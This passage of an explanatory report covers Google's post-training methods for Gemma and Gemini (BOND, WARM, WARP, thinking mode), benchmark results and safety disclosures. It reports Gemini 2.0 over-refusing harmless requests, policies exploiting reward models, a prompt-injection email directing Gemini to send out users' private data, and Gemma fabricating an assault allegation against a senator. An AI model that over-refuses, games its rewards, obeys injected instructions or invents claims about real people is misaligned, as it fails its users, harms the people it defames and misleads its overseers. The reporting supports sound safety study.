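where q is the probability that a random answer scores strictly lower than y, divided by p(y). When no single answer is very likely, q is close to 1 and the sum in brackets is close to N.

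With N = 4, all four samples miss the top tenth of answers 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so best-of-4 returns an answer from the top tenth 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sample. It returns an answer from the bottom half only when all four samples fall there, which happens 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, not their scores. In the RLHF solution with β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates an answer by five points multiplies its odds by e^50. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, however high its score. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking, but published no direct test.

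### How BOND trains the policy

BOND moves the policy towards the target by reducing a two-way divergence, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

D = (1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

Reducing the forward KL amounts to SFT on the best-of-N answers. Reducing the reverse KL amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of about log p(y) and a KL penalty. This reward penalizes bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. Moving from the bottom tenth of the ranking to the middle adds 1.6, while moving from the middle to the top adds only 0.7. In tests on Gemma 7B, an equal mix of the two divergences (w = 0.5) gave a higher reward at a given distance from the starting model than either alone.

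A large N would need many samples for every prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoided this by using a moving reference. If a model already gives best-of-2 answers, taking the better of two of its answers is the same as taking the best of four from the original model, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

Their practical version, J-BOND, continuously updates the reference as a moving average of the policy, like WARP's anchor. For each prompt, it samples two answers from the reference and one from the policy, and trains the policy to imitate the better reference answer. The policy's answer receives a penalty of log 16, about 2.8, only if it scores below both reference answers. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2, the same as in the full formula.

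With J-BOND, developers do not have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but they must still decide when to stop training. The effective N keeps growing during training, and Sessa and colleagues warned that too large an N eventually leads the policy to exploit the reward model.

### Results on Gemma 7B and the Gemma 1.1 question

The researchers compared J-BOND with REINFORCE at four penalty strengths. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the REINFORCE runs. The table shows the best version of each method. The first two rows give Gemini's ratings on the scale used in the WARP comparisons, where 0.5 means "slightly better".

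| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

Sessa and colleagues called the improvement significant and consistent, but only the GSM8K and GPQA gains are large. The differences in answer quality are tiny, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals.

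In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025) argued that iterative BOND uses samples and computation too inefficiently to be practical. They developed an alternative based on iterative BOND's connection with self-play, in which a model learns by competing with itself. J-BOND partly addresses the inefficiency by using only three samples per prompt.

Google may have used BOND in Gemma 1.1, well before Gemma 3. In the model card *gemma-1.1-2b-it*, it credited the model's gains to an unnamed "novel RLHF method". The timing fits, since Gemma 1.1 came out a few months before the BOND paper. J-BOND's GSM8K score of 54.2% is also close to the 55.6% that Ramé and colleagues reported for Gemma 1.1 in *WARP*, though the test conditions may have differed. However, the BOND paper does not mention Gemma 1.1, so the link is undocumented.

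### The Gemma 3 recipe

Gemma 3 came in sizes of about 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accepted images as input. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the post-training in a few paragraphs. The Gemma team distilled the models from a large instruction-tuned teacher, then trained them with reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP.

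The team did not say what the improvements were, which model was the teacher or how the methods were combined. For distillation, they cited the on-policy paper by Agarwal and colleagues and two older papers, but did not say whether the student model generated the text it trained on. They had been clearer about this for Gemma 2.

They named three sources of reward:

- averaged reward models trained on human feedback
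- the results of running code that the model had written
- checks of the model's answers to mathematics problems against known correct answers.

The last two are less prone to reward hacking than a learned reward model, because a persuasive but wrong answer gets no reward. But a model can still reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, or write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. These rewards also cannot measure tone, tact or most aspects of safety, so developers still need human feedback or another model's judgement for those.

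### What improved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

| Measure | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| HiddenMath (unpublished mathematics problems) | 14.8 | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| FACTS Grounding (faithfulness to a supplied document) | 62.4 | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
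| Arena score | 1220 | 1338 | 1302 |

Gemma 3 27B led Gemma 2 by 118 points on Arena, which implies that it would win about 66% of votes between the two. Its score was preliminary, from 8 March 2025, and covered text only.

Mathematics scores improved most, while recall of facts barely changed. The gain on HiddenMath makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised published problems. The 4B model likewise scored 75.6 on MATH, well above the old 27B model, but only 4.0 on SimpleQA, less than half the old model's score. Post-training can teach a model to use what it knows, but a small model can store only a limited number of facts, and rewarding correct mathematics does not teach it new ones.

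This pattern fits the new mathematics rewards but does not prove that they caused the gain, because Google also changed the pre-training. It added images and more multilingual data, and it used distillation for every size, including the 27B model, which it had trained without distillation in Gemma 2. The team ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to measure its effect, on the attention layers, long inputs, the size of the pre-training teacher and the handling of images. None tested a post-training method, so no one outside Google can tell how much distillation, BOND, WARM, WARP and the new rewards each contributed to the gains.

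### Safety testing before release

The Gemma team filtered harmful material from the pre-training data and used SFT and RLHF to steer the models away from breaking Google's content policies. These policies cover child sexual abuse, harmful disclosure of personal information, hate speech and harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

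The team measured the violation rate with the same kind of test as for Gemma 2 and described the rate as "significantly low overall". It gave no figure and no comparison with Gemma 2, so readers cannot tell whether the new recipe made the models safer.

The team also tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged it low, again without giving scores. The biological, radiological and nuclear tests were multiple-choice, so they measured what the model knew but not how well it could guide someone through a dangerous procedure.

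Google had also published tests of hacking, self-copying and persuasion for Gemma 2, but it did not repeat them for Gemma 3. The team said that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a less capable one, and that it was balancing development speed with targeted testing. This reasoning is sound for capability but weaker for misuse if the more capable model is a Gemini, because Google does not release Gemini's weights.

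The team again expected a negligible effect on overall risk, given the larger open models already available. Its Arena table gives this some support, since one open model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 1363, ahead of Gemma 3 27B. But DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, while a compressed version of Gemma 3 27B takes up about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a high-end home computer. The team compared what the models can do but not how many people can run them privately. It said it had not received any reports of malicious use of Gemma.

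### The withdrawal from AI Studio

On 31 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, reported Gemma's best-known failure since its release. She said the model had made up a sexual assault allegation against her and supplied links to fake news articles to support it, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations* (2025).

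Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google replied that it had not meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and the withdrawal could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

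On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote again to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

Google's reply is consistent with its own benchmarks. Gemma 3 was then the current generation, and its SimpleQA score showed it was a poor source of facts. But Google had trained it on examples of hedging and refusal to reduce invented answers, and a user typing a question into a chat window has no reason to know the SimpleQA score. The published list of content policies also has no category for false statements about real people, so a low violation rate would be weak evidence that the model avoids this kind of error.

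### Distress-like answers under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) reported a stranger fault in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and rejected the models' answers over several turns, often with only a neutral request to try again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair or self-criticism. The ratings describe the text and do not show whether the model feels anything.

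Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in 35% of its answers, and in over 70% in eight-turn conversations. No model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached 1%. A typical Gemma answer included the line "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the worst ones became incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced long, self-critical apologies but remained coherent. Two authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude both rated the answers and was one of the models tested. But when an OpenAI model rated a sample of 260 answers again, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

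Soligo and colleagues compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the open models Gemma, Qwen and OLMo to find out where the behaviour came from. Pre-trained models only continue text, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of an answer. They took these openings from Gemma's frustrated answers and reworded them to remove Gemma's style.

The pre-trained models behaved similarly. Post-training then increased expressions of frustration in Gemma and reduced them in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was still neutral, instruction-tuned Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for pre-trained Gemma and none for instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from ten openings, each continued 50 times. The decrease in the other two families is stronger evidence that Gemma's post-training was responsible.

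The experiment cannot show which part of post-training caused the behaviour. Distillation may be the cause, because a student model can pick up its teacher's habits and Gemini models show a milder form of the same behaviour. But Google did not name Gemma 3's teacher, and no one has published a test of this explanation. The human-feedback rewards could also be the cause, if raters favoured effusive apologies.

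The behaviour was easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, with one calm and one frustrated answer in each pair. They used these to train Gemma with direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The share of highly frustrated answers fell from 35% to 0.3%. The change carried over to other kinds of question and did not lower scores in mathematics or reasoning. They still recommended preventing the problem earlier in training, because a late fix in a more capable model might hide the signs without removing the cause.

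In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, a follow-up on Gemma 4, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways of provoking the same frustration, without success.

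## What Google disclosed about Gemini and Gemma 4, 2023 to 2026

Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so outsiders know about its post-training mainly from what the company publishes. In its reports on Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5, Google described stages much like Gemma's, but in the post-training sections it named none of the four methods it had cited for Gemma: on-policy distillation, WARM, WARP and BOND. The Gemma 4 team also cited none of the papers on those methods, although they called their process similar to Gemma 3's.

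### Gemini 1.0

Google published its report on Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, two months before the first Gemma. *Gemini* (2023) describes collecting prompts that resembled real use, followed by SFT, reward modelling and RLHF. The team ran the last two stages as a loop, collecting more data and improving the reward model as reinforcement learning pushed the policy to the limits of what the reward model could judge.

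The team also measured how much RLHF helped on questions about images, which the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports did not do. Raters preferred the model trained with both SFT and RLHF to one trained with SFT alone by an average of 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The gain was small, since Ramé and colleagues used the same range in *WARP*, where 0.5 meant "slightly better".

Safety tuning focused on prompts likely to draw harmful answers. The team listed about 20 types of harm and gathered prompts from policy experts, language models and automated attacks. For SFT, the team loosely adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises answers to follow written principles. Google used versions of its own content policies as the principles. For RLHF, the team added safety comparisons to the reward model's training data. Text-only safety examples did not work for harmful prompts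 that combined text with images, so the team built a separate set for those.

The team reported that violation rates had fallen over time and that medical advice and harassment had particular room for improvement, but it gave no rates.

### Gemini 2.5 and its rewards

By July 2025 Google was putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. The stages of post-training were still SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the team now trained on more varied tasks, including some that needed several steps and software tools. The team also used Gemini to help control the quality of the training data. The paper credits changes to the reinforcement-learning algorithm with keeping longer runs stable, but does not name the algorithm or describe the changes.

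Some rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program could check the result, as with Gemma 3's mathematics and programming tasks. For safety and helpfulness, the team combined a reward model trained on human preferences with a critic, a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Developers usually need new human comparisons to correct a reward model, but they can correct a critic by rewriting its rubric. A critic also makes mistakes, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

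Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher on Arena than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which implies it would win about 67% of votes between them. Google had also changed the architecture and pre-training, so post-training accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

### Fewer refusals and more violations

The Gemini team considered the 2.0 models substantially safer than the 1.5 models but too quick to refuse harmless requests. They trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less. The table shows each model's change relative to the Gemini 1.5 model in the same class.

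| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, questions about images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Both Flash models have the same baseline, so their columns are comparable. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on all three violation measures but much better on helpfulness.

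Automated red teaming, in which language models search for prompts that make the target model fail, showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced dangerous content in 26.9% of these tests, compared with 25.2% for 2.0 Flash and 38.3% for 1.5 Flash. Its rate of unhelpful answers fell from 8.1% to 6.6%. The attacking models had learned from their earlier successes, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users would see such content.

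Google's reviewers read the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. They found the losses concentrated in requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative writing. A group outside the development team ran tests with prompts the developers had not seen and found lower violation rates than for earlier Gemini models in most formats. Google gave figures for the losses but not for these tests, whose results were more favourable.

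Gemini 2.5 improved more clearly at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In Google's test, an email told Gemini to send the user's private information to the attacker. The most effective attack succeeded in 98.4% of scenarios against 2.0 Flash, 53.6% against 2.5 Flash and 63.8% against 2.5 Pro. The team attributed the improvement to training on such attacks, a step it added for Gemini 2.5.

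Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 hacking exercises in the easier set, 11 of 13 in the middle set and 1 of 13 in the hardest. Gemma 2 27B had solved 34, 1 and 0 of the same exercises. In a newer test, Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved 6 of 12 problems designed for experienced security professionals. This took it past a warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, though Google judged that it had not reached the level at which it might pose a significant risk of severe harm. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

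### Late and scattered documentation

This safety information came out well after the model's release. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and safety. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

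The card that followed drew more criticism. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that its lateness and missing test results suggested Google had released the model before finishing safety testing. He said Google might instead be holding back results until the model was no longer a preview. The full report in July supplied many of the missing results, months after people had started using the model.

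Later model cards often rely on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its safety policies, known limitations and approach to evaluation. Google also discloses little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on disclosing how it acquires data, after Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods" without saying which.

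Google published far more about safety for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, about one of which covers model training. Much of the rest concerns dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse and the risk of losing control of the model. It includes an assessment of specification gaming, in which a model follows the literal instructions of a task but misses its purpose. Reward hacking is one form of this problem. Google DeepMind also found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research overall.

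On 10 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. As of 23 November, Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, had no separate entry for Carbon. This does not show that Carbon lacked documentation, because Google sometimes covers two models with one card.

### Evidence that methods passed between Gemma and Gemini

The documented transfers of technology went from Gemini to Gemma. Google subtitled the first Gemma report "Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology". Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and its training used a technique from Gemini 2.5 for continuing a run when some chips fail.

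Some people worked on both families. LLMpeople links Bachem to the Gemini 1.0 report, and Dadashi and Hussenot describe working on Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who announced Gemini 4 Carbon, is listed as a contributor to Gemma 4. These people could easily have brought the methods to Gemini, but their work on both families does not show that Google used the methods there.

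The Gemini 1.0 report came out before WARM, WARP and BOND were published, so it could not have cited them. *Gemini 2.5* came out after all four methods, so their absence from it is stronger evidence that Google did not use them, but it describes post-training too generally to rule any of them out. The unnamed changes to the algorithm might include averaging or BOND, or something unrelated.

The report gives more detail about distillation, which Google used for Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models. To save space, the team stored the teacher model's probabilities for only some of the possible next tokens. Storing them in advance works for a fixed set of texts but not for on-policy distillation, where the student model generates new texts during training. The report therefore appears to describe ordinary distillation on fixed texts, though Google could have added on-policy distillation later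 in training.

The claim that Bachem's research shaped Gemini's post-training is therefore an inference from shared staff and similar methods. It is unconfirmed whether Gemini 4 uses any of the four.

### The Gemma 4 recipe

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, published in July 2026, covers five models. The largest has 31 billion weights, and the smallest, E2B, has about 5 billion, of which Google counts 2.3 billion as effective. Gemma 4 was still the latest numbered generation in late November. Google's list of model cards shows two later additions to the family, DiffusionGemma in June and EmbeddingGemma 2 in October.

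The Gemma 4 team described post-training in a few paragraphs. Their approach was similar to Gemma 3's, and the significant difference was a new thinking mode. They did not name a reinforcement-learning algorithm or mention a teacher model or the sources of reward. Their description of data filtering closely matches the one for Gemma 1.

The credits are some evidence that the earlier methods remained in use. All seven people Google credited with CodeGemma's reinforcement learning, including Bachem, are core contributors to Gemma 4. So is Alexandre Ramé, the first author of *WARM* and *WARP*. But Google could still have dropped or replaced any one method while using a "similar" approach.

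### What the thinking mode does

In thinking mode, Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to solve a hard problem before it writes the first word of its answer. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation and build on earlier results. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408.

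Google used reinforcement learning to train Gemini to think before answering. Gemini 2.5 adjusts how long it thinks, and users can set a limit. The Gemini team found that a higher limit made the model considerably more accurate in mathematics, programming and science. Users turn on Gemma 4's thinking mode with a marker in the instructions at the start of a conversation. The Gemma 4 team did not explain how they trained this mode.

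The mode makes it harder to compare Gemma 4 with its predecessor.

| Benchmark | Thinking in Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | On | 89.2 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | On | 84.3 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | On | 80.0 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | On | 85.2 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
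| RULER (finding and using facts in long texts) | Off | 96.4 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| GraphWalks (following links in long texts) | Off | 82.3 | 4.1 | 32.8 |

The Gemma 4 team labelled Gemma 3 "non-thinking" in their table of image benchmarks but not for the text benchmarks, although Gemma 3 had no thinking mode. The rise from 20.8 to 89.2 on AIME therefore combines the effect of much longer reasoning with any other improvements in the model. Scores for Gemma 4 with thinking turned off would separate the two, but the team published none for AIME or GPQA.

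Thinking cannot explain the whole improvement, because the 31B model also did far better on the long-text tests, where neither model used thinking. However, Google had also changed how the model handles long texts. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the AIME result, because the pre-training data ended in January 2025, before the 2026 competition took place.

The E2B model beat the much larger Gemma 3 27B at mathematics and programming but scored lower on MMLU Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge. Gemma 3's 4B model had shown the same pattern against Gemma 2.

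### Reading the Arena scores

On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had an Arena score of 1451 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366. That 85-point lead implies that Gemma 4 would win about 62% of votes between them. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508 and would win about 58% of votes against Gemma 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 1456, which is within the margin of error of Gemma 4's score.

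Gemma 3's score in March 2025 was 1338, 28 points lower than in the 2026 ranking. As with reward scores, only the differences between Arena scores have meaning. The scale can shift as new models join and voters ask different questions, and Gemma 3's first score was preliminary. Subtracting that score from Gemma 4's would overstate the gap in the 2026 ranking, giving a lead of 113 points and a win rate of 66%.

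In the same ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1458 with thinking and 1456 without, a difference well within the margin of error. If voters respond to Gemma similarly, its Arena gain owes little to the new thinking mode, however much the mode helps on AIME.

### Gemma 4's safety claims

The Gemma 4 team reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. They tested the models without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" for text and images at every model size.

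The Gemma 4 team reported no violation or refusal rates, though it wrote that the model undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google's published figures for Gemini 2.5 were detailed enough to reveal a regression, but readers of the Gemma 4 report cannot check for one. Google also found slightly higher violation rates in Gemini 2.5 when it counted the visible reasoning, and the Gemma 4 team did not say whether its tests covered visible reasoning.

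Gemma 4's published list of content policies is shorter than Gemma 3's. It no longer has categories for medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus or harmful disclosure of personal information, though the team did filter some personal information from the training data. It still has no category for false statements about real people, the problem that led Google to withdraw Gemma 3 from AI Studio. The team left misinformation largely to developers and gave them guidance on handling it.

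The report also gives no results for hacking or knowledge of weapons. This omission matters more than it did for Gemma 3, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed Google's warning threshold for cyberattacks a year earlier, and Gemma 4 may have similar abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on a set of LiveCodeBench programming problems, and Gemma 4 31B scored 80.0% on a later set. Programming scores are a poor substitute for hacking tests, but these suggest that Gemma 4 may be close to the level that led Google to speed up its safeguards for Gemini.
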